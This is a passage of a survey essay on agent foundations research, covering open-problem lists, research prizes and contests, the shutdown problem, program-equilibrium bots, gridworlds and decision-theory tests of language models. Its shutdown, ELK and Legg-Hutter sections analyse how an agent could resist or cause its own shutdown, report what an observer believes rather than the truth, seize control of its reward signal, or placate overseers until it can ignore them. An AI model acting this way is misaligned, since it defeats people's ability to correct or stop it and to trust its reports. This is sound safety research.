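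In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it runs. This specifies which counterfactual to consider, but they left open how to construct it in general. Demski and Garrabrant still counted logical counterfactuals among the major open problems when they updated *Embedded Agency* in August 2020.

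Later researchers have made progress partly by changing the question. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that faces one decision after another. For each decision, simple hypotheses recommend options and promise rewards. The agent must keep testing the hypotheses that promise more than it expects to get, but it may ignore those that deliver less than they promise. If it faces the choice between $5 and $10 often enough, it learns to take the $10 almost every time, without ever having to work out what an untaken action would have brought. Like logical induction, this is a precise requirement, and the paper proves that some agents meet it. The requirement can't help with a choice that comes up only once, as in Soares's universe.

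*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, extending the theory of AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. While such an agent is unsure what it will do, it can calculate the probable results of each action without dividing by zero, and it can reason about other agents that run similar algorithms. This makes the probabilities well defined, but Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic ray example shows that well-defined counterfactuals can still be unreasonable.

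## Lists of open problems, prizes and contests

A newcomer who can't yet make a vague question precise can look for one that someone else has already made precise. Researchers in agent foundations have published lists of such questions, and several funders have offered money for answers.

### Problems from three lists

Soares sent newcomers to look for problems on MIRI's research forum, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which opened in 2015. By March 2019, LessWrong and a sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, had replaced it.

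In 2017 Garrabrant posted a question there about agents that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Each agent follows a rule that gives its probability of cooperating with each possible opponent. Garrabrant asked whether there is a space of agents $X$ in which every continuous rule of this kind belongs to some agent. Formally, the question is whether some $X$ has a continuous map onto $[0,1]^X$, the space of continuous functions from $X$ to the numbers between 0 and 1.

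If agents could only cooperate or defect, the answer would be no. An agent with the rule "do the opposite of what your opponent does against its own copy" would, when facing its own copy, have to do the opposite of what it does. Allowing agents to act with probabilities removes the contradiction, because this agent can cooperate half the time. The problem is almost well-posed. Garrabrant left some choice about which kinds of space to allow, but a topologist could start on it without any opinion about AI. Sam Eisenstat later offered a solution that uses reflective oracles.

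Vanessa Kosoy's list, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), starts from the weaknesses of AIXI and requires more background. Its ninth research direction concerns UMDPs, worlds in which a learner has to work out from its observations which states are possible. The learner's *regret* is the reward it loses compared with someone who knew the world from the start. Kosoy asks for a proof of "the existence of an algorithm for interacting with an unknown communicating UMDP" whose regret scales with the number of states, the number of actions and the diameter. "Communicating" means that the learner can get from any state to any other, and the diameter measures how many steps that takes.

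The only loose phrase is "scales with", but it matters. Suppose the world is a terminal that gives a reward when the learner types a secret string of 20 ones and zeros. About 40 states are enough to describe it, since each state only has to record how many digits have been typed and whether they are all correct so far. But the learner has about a million strings to try. Each extra digit adds two states and doubles the number of strings, so no bound polynomial in the number of states can hold. Kosoy describes password games elsewhere in the list, and later added a note that they cause difficulty here too. Other researchers had already studied UMDPs under another name and avoided this difficulty by assuming that random behaviour will probably reach every state. Kosoy considers this assumption too narrow, so a newcomer could look for a better one.

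This list was precise enough for readers to correct. One reader questioned a conjecture on how to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, asking whether the goal could be changed in situations the agent never gets into without changing which behaviour is best. Kosoy replied, "Good catch, the conjecture as stated is obviously false", and suggested repairs.

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student of Ming Li and Marcus Hutter, wrote *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* for "a decent mathematician" who is willing to read further. One of the problems is to find precisely where AIXI lies between $\Delta^0_1$ and $\Delta^0_4$, which are levels on a scale logicians use to measure how far something is from being computable. A program can settle questions at the first level. At the second, a program can revise its answer repeatedly and will eventually settle on one, but nobody can tell when it has done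 so. Jan Leike showed in his doctoral thesis that AIXI is above the first level and no higher than the fourth. The problem is well-posed, and any specialist in computability could recognise a solution.

Other items are vaguer. Wyeth doubts that an agent would work well if it chose its actions by sampling from Solomonoff's distribution, and adds "Prove it", but doesn't define working well. On AIXI as an embedded agent, Wyeth was "not prepared to construct a list of explicit mathematical problems". The most precise questions on the list are therefore about an agent separate from its environment, for which the theory was already exact. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) later set out to make some of AIXI's alleged failures precise and prove that they occur.

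### A $50,000 prize with one entry

In September 2022, ALTER, an Israeli research organisation, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to Kosoy's agenda, mainly to find people to hire. Entrants had more than a year to produce either a new theorem that was hard to prove or an unexpected definition with "an array of natural properties". Kosoy gave examples of earlier results that would have qualified. Judges would score entries out of 16, and the winner needed at least 12 points.

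ALTER's contest received only one entry, which did not win. Clear problems and a large prize were evidently not enough to attract more. Many of the eligible topics used infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth. Few people outside Kosoy's circle had studied it, and ALTER didn't promise mentoring because it wanted researchers who could manage with little guidance. An entrant might therefore have spent a year learning the theory and earned nothing.

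MIRI had once hoped to offer far more. In 2016 it told Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, but only after it had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. MIRI expected to raise at most $2 million that year, and Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000.

### The shutdown problem

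One problem from the 2014 agenda later attracted philosophers, lawyers and experimenters. The shutdown problem asks how to build a useful AI system that lets people switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, under which an agent with an off-button would:

1. shut down if someone presses the button;
2. have no incentive to prevent the press;
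3. have no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to;
4. make sure that any new agents it builds also behave this way;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious attempt uses one score, $U_N$, for normal operation and another, $U_S$, for shutting down. Suppose a robot scores 10 for finishing its job and 1 for shutting down when told, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. If the robot leaves the button alone, it expects 5.5. If it can give up 1 point to block the button, it gets 9, so it does. If the designers raise the shutdown score to 20, the robot presses the button itself. The two scores have to match exactly, but *Utility indifference* points out that designers can't match them in advance because they can't foresee how well the robot will be able to do.

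Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction term, $\theta$, that does the matching automatically:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + \theta & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases} \qquad \theta = \max_a E[U_N \mid a] - \max_a E[U_S \mid a]$$

In the example, $\theta$ is 9, so the robot now gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. It would lose a point by blocking it, so it leaves the button alone.

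But a robot that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep the button working. If a helper without an off-switch is slightly cheaper to build, the robot will build that one, which breaks the fourth requirement. Carey and Everitt (2023) add in *Human Control* that such an agent need not make sure it receives the correct instruction.

It also matters when the designers calculate the compensation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version that compensates the agent for shutting down with the value it would expect from continuing, calculated when it reaches the button. Suppose a route past the button is worth 6 and a detour is worth 8. If the agent reached the button, it would get 6 either way and be indifferent to shutting down, but it will take the detour and avoid the button because the detour is worth more.

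Suppose instead that the compensation for each action $a$ is the average score in the cases where nobody presses the button. The expected total is then:

$$E[U \mid a] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a]$$

Suppose the job is equally likely to succeed (10 points) or fail (0 points). If the button is unrelated to the outcome, the agent expects 5 points. But if the agent has someone press the button whenever the job fails, every case without a press is a success, and it expects 10. This gives it a strong incentive to get the button pressed, which the third requirement rules out. Researchers call this "managing the news".

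### Has someone already solved it?

Experts disagree about whether any agent has met all five of Soares's requirements. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, constructed agents that he says meet all five and a sixth of his own. Carey and Everitt wrote in 2023 that no algorithm so far had met them all. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that an agent that maximises the sum of a single reward can't meet all five in every world of a class where it can replace its reward with a constant larger than anything it could otherwise earn. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to convert any goal into one that meets the first three requirements and the fifth, with an extension for the fourth.

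These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because each is based on a different mathematical model and a different reading of the requirements. The original list was partly informal, so researchers had to choose what "incentive" means and what the agent can do to itself. A mathematician can check any of the proofs, but to decide whether one of them solves the shutdown problem, researchers must decide whether its model is the right one, and they have not agreed on a model.

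### A contest for newcomers

In late 2022, AI Alignment Awards announced a contest on the shutdown problem and another on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The organisers knew of only "a handful of serious attempts" at either problem. They told people who had never done alignment research, "you're our main target audience". Entrants could propose a solution, define the problem better or identify new difficulties, in up to 500 words plus optional supporting material. The top prize was $100,000, although the organisers expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000.

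The judges were Soares, Wentworth, Richard Ngo of OpenAI and Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student at Cambridge. If there were many entries, students and other junior researchers would screen them first. An early version of the rules gave half the marks for explaining how the proposal dealt with a core problem, a quarter for understanding the problem and a quarter for admitting limitations. These criteria reward a good explanation, but a reader couldn't use them to tell whether a proposal works. Sam Bowman, a machine learning researcher, warned that subjective criteria, a lot of money and judges from a small community would look "pretty fishy to established researchers". The organisers replied that they would have preferred precise criteria, but that nobody had yet defined the problems well enough to write them.

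The two contests drew 118 entries, and AI Alignment Awards gave seven main prizes of between $5,000 and $16,000. Open Philanthropy contributed $75,000 for the contest on shutdown, which accounted for four of the main prizes. One prize of $6,000 went to Elliot Nelson, who suggested making shutdown attractive to an agent by improving its beliefs before people switch it on again. Another $6,000 went to a group including Ethan Perez that had used language models to write tests of other language models. The other two prizes for work on shutdown were for theorems.

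Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two attractive conditions conflict. The first is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher average score. The second is that if one action scores higher than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer it, whatever the two actions do to the chance of shutdown. An agent that doesn't care about shutdown should meet the second condition, because it wouldn't give up any points to change that chance. Numbers like these show the conflict:

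| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 11 | 2.9 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

Under the first condition, the agent prefers A to B and C to D. Under the second, it prefers B to C and D to A. Together, these preferences form a cycle. Soares expected this result to help in analysing other proposals, because anyone who proposes a solution now has to say which condition it breaks. A newcomer can ask the same question about their own idea in an afternoon.

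### The philosophers arrive

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, won the largest prize, $16,000. He stated the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that the difficulty also affects many agents that do not maximise a utility function.

Thorstad (2026) explains the main theorem clearly in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely, and it cares only about what happens afterwards. It does better by making a press less likely if it prefers what happens without one, and more likely if it prefers what happens after one. It reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

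Thornley's solution uses what he calls a *preferential gap* rather than ordinary indifference, which a tiny bonus on either side would turn into a preference. For example, someone torn between jobs in two cities is usually still torn after one employer offers another £10. Thornley wants to train agents to have this kind of gap between any two futures in which the button is pressed at different times. They would still prefer better outcomes to worse ones when comparing futures in which it is pressed at the same time.

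Thornley, the newcomer found through the contest, later presented the problem to decision theorists in a philosophy paper, as an engineering problem they were well placed to help with. Thornley's restatement soon proved useful in other fields. *The Law of Stop* (2026) uses Thornley's theorems in a legal analysis of the power to halt AI agents, and *ShutdownMod* (2026), which introduces a new way of testing AI models, takes its definition of the shutdown problem from Soares and colleagues and from Thornley.

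The wider audience also questioned the problem itself. Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, since people may want an agent to encourage shutdown if it is about to do something catastrophic. He also argues that the technical solutions greatly reduce performance. *Corrigibility Transformation* similarly criticizes Thornley's proposal and adds that his agents treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

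Designers could also reject Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself, and make it dislike tampering. It is hard to make the dislike strong enough, because an agent that loses 100 points for tampering will still do it to gain 101. *The Law of Stop* cites a 2025 paper by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, who conclude that the penalty "should be infinitely larger" than anything at stake in the task.

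### A contest in which entrants could refute themselves

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group founded by Paul Christiano, ran a contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have information showing that the diamond is gone, and the task is to train it to report this when asked.

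Training the system on questions that people can check does not ensure that it is honest. A system that has learned to report whatever a person watching the camera would believe also answers those questions correctly. Its answers differ from an honest system's only when the camera is misleading, which is when people can't check them.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), states how a proposal fails. ARC looked for a case in which a system trained by the proposed method would give plainly bad answers "despite knowing better". The case did not have to be likely, and ARC had found one for every strategy it had thought of. Entrants could therefore look for such a case themselves before submitting. The method was not perfectly clear, though, and one entrant posted rough proposals in the post's comments to find out why ARC thought its existing counterexamples already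 covered them.

The first round of the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000, according to the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000–20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000.

Entrants to ARC's ELK contest needed much less preparation than those competing for the ALTER prize, and they could win money for an interesting idea even if it had a counterexample. ARC learned that many people could produce such ideas, but the problem remained unsolved. Counterexamples showed which ideas failed, but researchers still needed a new concept to build one that worked. ARC then stopped evaluating proposals for the contest. It later said that a different open problem, how to formalise the presumption of independence,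 was central to its own approach to ELK.

### What prizes attracted

An earlier series of prizes accepted almost any work on alignment. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *From Announcement* that the first round, at the end of 2017, drew more than 40 entries, and they tripled the planned prize money to $15,000. The fourth round, a year later, drew ten entries. One of its two first prizes, worth $7,500, went to Demski and Garrabrant for *Embedded Agency*. Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the series in *Announcement* because participation kept falling.

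| Contest | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round (2017) | More than 40 | $15,000 to 6 winners |
| AI Alignment Prize, fourth round (2018) | 10 | $20,000 in 4 prizes |
| ELK (2022) | 197 | $274,000 in 56 awards |
| AI Alignment Awards (2022–23) | 118, on two problems | 7 main prizes of $5,000–16,000 and 5 of $1,000 |
| ALTER (2022–23) | 1 | None |

The contests differed in publicity, subject and length of entry as well as in how clear their problems were, so the table can't show that clear problems attract more entrants. It does suggest that more people enter when a first attempt takes little work and has a fair chance of earning something.

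Participants in the alignment prize gave similar reasons for its decline. One said that the early winners' entries looked so polished that beginners gave up. Another said that the money mostly went to people who would have done the work anyway. But Alexander Turner, the other first-prize winner in the fourth round, had developed an earlier prize-winning idea in his spare time while researching molecule design. And without the prize, Kosoy would probably have written the first version of the learning-theoretic agenda, which gave other people a list of problems, much later or not at all. One of the organisers concluded that "beginners need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes", and suggested paying for study and mentoring instead.

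### Why good problems are scarce

Stating a good problem usually takes much of the work of solving it. Armstrong had to see that an agent's incentive to resist its off-button comes from a difference between two expected scores before he could ask for a utility function that leaves the agent indifferent to the button. A term correcting for that difference was then an obvious thing to try. Researchers seeking a theory of logical uncertainty similarly found their criterion and their algorithm together. Wyeth could write down exact questions about AIXI's computability because Hutter and Leike had spent years on the definitions, but had no such definitions for embedded AIXI. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a funding page of the British government's AI Security Institute, expresses the hope that formalising the right intuitive concept could make a problem that looked hopeless suddenly approachable.

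The opposing view is that there were plenty of problems but researchers explained them badly. Kosoy writes that there are more "shovel-ready" problems than researchers. Holtman, commenting on the shutdown contest, called the technical side of corrigibility "mostly solved" and complained that people online ignored the papers with proofs and argued about informal proposals instead. Thornley's success supports this view, because the requirements had been public since 2015 and a shorter statement with more general theorems brought in people new to them.

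Better explanations probably would have helped with problems that somebody already understood, such as shutdown and much of Kosoy's list, but they couldn't have produced a list of problems about embedded AIXI, because no one had such a list in mind. The single entry for the ALTER prize suggests that even a precise problem attracts few people if they must first learn a new theory largely on their own.

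Agent foundations researchers have published little about applying AI theorem provers to these problems. Wyeth and Kosoy wrote their lists for human mathematicians. An AI prover could try to place AIXI on the computability scale, because that question is already precisely stated. For embedded AIXI, someone would first have to formulate a statement to prove.

### Public money for alignment theory

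Governments have recently tried paying researchers before they do the work. In July 2025 UK AISI and its partners launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million. Along with the call, they published a list of research problems in areas they thought the AI safety community underrated. One problem concerns debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. UK AISI wants to know how to deal with debates in which honesty is far harder than deception, and complexity theorists can approach this question with their existing tools.

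*UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), a message from the organisers to users of the proof-checking software Lean, also invited experts in complexity theory, learning theory and software verification who had never worked on safety.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported in February 2026 that more than 800 applications had arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans, and 60 projects shared funding that had grown to £27 million. The projects extend well beyond agent foundations, to subjects such as economics and the training of neural networks. But the terms address several complaints about the earlier prizes. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could discuss their ideas with an experienced alignment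 researcher.

In February 2026, UK AISI promised another round that summer. It later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

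## Experiments, simulations and benchmarks

In most of the prize contests, judges had to read each entry and form an opinion. In image recognition, a shared test called ImageNet made much of this judgment unnecessary. Agent foundations never had an equivalent, but researchers in and around the field did write scoring rules, play programs against each other and, more recently, give decision problems to language models. A good score on some of these tests is only loosely connected to the theory behind them.

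### A universal score for intelligence

The 2014 agenda asks what metric would capture how well an agent performs in the real world. In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein give an example of "the type of formalization we are looking for", a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. It scores an agent $\pi$ by the rewards it would collect in every environment that a computer could simulate:

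$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment, $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simpler environments get more weight, as in Solomonoff's formula. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

No machine can calculate the exact score, but in 2011 Legg and Joel Veness built an approximate version that anyone could use to test a learning algorithm. It generates random programs, lets an agent interact with each one and averages the rewards. The result depends on the programming language, because the language determines which environments have short programs. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can bring any computable agent arbitrarily close to the top score.

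A more basic problem for embedded agents is that the environments in the sum exchange only actions, observations and rewards with the agent, so the measure leaves out cases like the Heating Up game. The reward is also part of what the agent observes, so an agent rewarded for seeing diamonds can get the maximum reward by putting pictures of them in front of its camera.

Soares and Fallenstein expect agents with very high scores to take control of their observations in this way. They add that punishing such an agent for interfering would only give it a reason to placate its programmers until it was powerful enough to ignore them. They therefore want a metric that scores what happens in the world, which again raises the problem of finding the diamond inside a model of the world.

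### Programs that read each other's source code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which began at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, is closer to an experiment. It studies a game in which two programs read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Each program gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing.

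Game theorists had known since the 1980s that a program can do well here by cooperating only with exact copies of itself. Nobody can exploit such a program, but it defects against a copy with one extra space in its code. The more flexible *FairBot* cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If these axioms prove only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot either.

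Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although mutual defection seems equally plausible because each is looking for a proof about the other. Let $A$ be "the first FairBot cooperates" and $B$ be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. If there is a proof of $A$, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so $B$ is true. In the same way, a proof of $B$ makes $A$ true.
2. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" provides a proof of each half. So if "$A$ and $B$" is provable, it is true.
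3. Step 2 follows from the two programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can prove it.
4. Löb's theorem now applies. If the axioms prove that a sentence is true if it is provable, they also prove the sentence itself. So "$A$ and $B$" is provable, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which led Demski and Garrabrant's program to take $5 instead of $10, here leads FairBots to cooperate with each other, even when they are written in different programming languages. Vladimir Slepnev had already proved the result in an unpublished draft.

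FairBot's proof search has no time limit, so nobody can simply run it. But a standard method in logic gives the result of any match between programs that decide only by what they can prove about their opponents' choices. The method works out the choices level by level. At level 0, every claim of the form "there is a proof of X" counts as true. At each higher level, such a claim counts as true only if X was true at every level below. After a few levels the choices stop changing, and these are the choices the programs actually make.

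For example, when FairBot plays DefectBot, which always defects, the statement "there is a proof that DefectBot cooperates" counts as true at level 0, so FairBot cooperates at that level. Because DefectBot defects at level 0, the statement is false from level 1 upwards, and FairBot defects.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | First program's real choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
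| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| FairBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so misses the extra dollar it would get by defecting. PrudentBot takes the dollar because it cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. For this additional proof it may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the claim does not have to hold at level 0.

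A beginner can invent a program of this kind and work out its matches with pencil and paper. Two of the paper's authors wrote software that checked its results. Few other parts of the field give such fast and definite answers, and the matches also led to general theorems. For example, if a program considers only its opponent's move against itself and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot, because once FairBot's cooperation is provable, the program cannot distinguish the two. PrudentBot avoids this by checking how its opponent plays against DefectBot.

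### Which program is best?

The calculation gives the result of each match, but the researchers wanted to know how a rational agent should choose. No program can do best against every opponent, because any program can face an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues describe "TrollBot", which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They do not expect TrollBots to appear in practice, but they could not turn that expectation into a definition of the best program, and they list this as an open problem.

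Even their preference for PrudentBot over FairBot depends on an argument about what agents owe each other. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated into something worse but didn't, so in a sense it "cooperated", yet hardly anyone would feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends. Readers may find this argument convincing, but it can't be tested by running matches between the bots.

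The results also depend on perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly on very long computations. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) covers FairBots that give up after checking every proof up to some length $k$. Two copies cooperate if $k$ is large enough and defect otherwise. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks how large $k$ has to be. As a first step that needs no experience in AI safety, he suggests writing a limited proof search for two simple agents in a weak logical system and recording the smallest $k$ at which they cooperate.

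Levine also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised this part of game theory in Lean, with software that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. A newcomer can therefore have a computer check proofs as well as the results of matches.

Other researchers have replaced the proof search with simulation. Each program runs its opponent's code and responds to the result. It also has a small chance of acting without simulating, so that the two programs do not simulate each other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a trial of one such program in a tournament.

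### The Benford test

Nobody can run the Benford test for logical uncertainty, though it looks like a benchmark. Garrabrant and colleagues based it on $3\uparrow^n 3$, an extremely fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. The first term is 27 and the second is 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s, and its first digit will probably never be known.

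Under Benford's law, about 30 per cent of such numbers should begin with a 1. A reasoner passes the test if its probabilities $P_n$ approach that figure:

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\text{"} 3\uparrow^n 3 \text{ begins with a 1"}) = \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.301$$

The condition concerns an endless sequence, so showing that a program passes or fails takes a proof, however many answers have been checked. A program can also cheat by answering 0.301 to every question. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted an algorithm that passes without having the number built in, and they proved that theirs does if the first digits have no pattern that a fast program could exploit.

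The test was useful as a target for a theorem, and it helped lead to logical induction. But it doesn't measure how soon an algorithm's probabilities become sensible, which someone choosing between two working programs would want to know.

### Gridworlds

In 2017, Leike, Legg and six colleagues at DeepMind released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of eight small, game-like environments in which an agent moves around a grid and learns from rewards. In several of them, the designers also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that reflects what they want it to do.

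One grid has an off-switch that has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the agent when it crosses a particular square on its way to the goal. The agent can make a detour to press a button that disables the switch. The detour can increase its rewards but lowers the hidden score. Another grid contains whisky, which gives a small immediate reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. Leike and colleagues tested A2C and Rainbow, two of the leading learning algorithms of the time, and neither performed satisfactorily in the eight environments.

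The off-switch grid measures whether an algorithm learns to press a particular button after many attempts. Its code was public, so a beginner could try a new algorithm and see within hours whether it did better. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues' work on corrigibility was about whether a system that understands its off-button has any incentive to interfere with it, including in ways nobody foresaw. In the grid, an algorithm could ignore the button just because it explores too little to discover what the button does.

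The gridworld agents are not embedded either, because their programs run outside the grid. The whisky is a simple stand-in for self-modification that changes how the agent behaves, but the agent cannot read or rewrite its own code.

### Newcomb's problem as an exam question

In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It may take both boxes or only the closed one. A very accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

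Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because it treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000.

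In December 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions about situations like this for testing language models. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the results under the name DTBench, there are 537 multiple-choice questions in two parts:

- **Capability (407 questions).** These have correct answers, because a question might ask what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. A second expert checked every answer. Random guessing scores 40 per cent, and a perfect reasoner should score close to 100.
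- **Attitudes (130 questions).** These ask what the model itself would recommend, for example in Newcomb's problem. They have no objectively correct answers, so they do not count towards the score.

The separation matters because both sides in the dispute can accept the capability score. A philosopher who takes both boxes and one who takes only the closed box can agree on what each theory implies, even if they disagree about which theory is right.

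More capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues found this in their original tests, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report of the same pattern in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also has a section on decision theory, so a leading developer now tests for something that once concerned mainly philosophers and MIRI.

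Models learn from human writing and from whatever their developers reward, and both can affect their opinions, so cleverer models could favor evidential decision theory without having discovered that it is right. For example, developers often have a model attempt a task many times and reinforce the attempts that do better than average. Suppose 16 attempts at a prisoner's dilemma play against each other, and half of them cooperate. The payoffs are 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 for a lone defector, whose opponent loses 1. On average the cooperators get $-0.07$ and the defectors 1.07, so training reinforces defection, even though the model would do best if every attempt cooperated. After training of this kind, Kimi K2.6 became more than three times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct one, although the training gave it no new argument for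 the theory.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes that writers often leave it unclear what it means for a decision theory to perform well. It proposes judging a theory by how well people would do if a policy or a school curriculum made a whole population follow it. The paper also introduces a new theory and proves that, under certain assumptions, it is the best by this standard. Other researchers can check the proof, but a defender of another theory may accept it and still reject the standard. Defenders of causal decision theory, for example, already agree that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer, but still think it is rational to take both.

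### Language models that meet their own kind

Two AI agents often run on the same model, so the old puzzle of how to play against a copy of oneself has become a practical question. Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. The models included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were not their makers' strongest. Each model made ten choices at each level of similarity.

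With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. When similarity was mentioned, six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven out of ten cases at 80 per cent similarity, but never at 100 per cent.

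The researchers also offer a theory of this behaviour. Suppose that if one player changes its choice, the other makes the same change with probability $b$. In the dollar version of the game above, two defectors get $1 each. If one switches to cooperating, it gets $2 with probability $b$ and otherwise nothing, so switching pays when:

$$2b > 1$$

Mutual defection is therefore stable only if $b$ is at most one half. Changing the payoffs moves this threshold, which is a testable prediction. Kundu and colleagues found that the models mostly responded to new payoffs as the theory predicts, and that models told to reason for longer fitted the theory better.

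This test of how language models behave could have contradicted the theory, but it doesn't show how they should behave. Some of the cooperation looks more like a response to wording than careful reasoning. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when they learned that a score existed but was unavailable, and some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the same measure in terms of differences.

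### Building the agent that the theory describes

Another kind of experiment turns a theory into a working program. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent based on infra-Bayesianism, the theory that few people outside Kosoy's circle had studied when ALTER offered its prize. Fourteen of the paper's fifteen authors were participants in a mentoring programme, and the fifteenth was their mentor. They had a clear first check on their code, because an infra-Bayesian agent without the special kind of uncertainty that the theory adds should behave exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. In their tests, the two agents' curves coincided.

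In the main experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One pays a point 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of costing 1,000 points. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent gives no such probability and picks the lever with the best worst case. These are the results for agents that always take what currently looks best:

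| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
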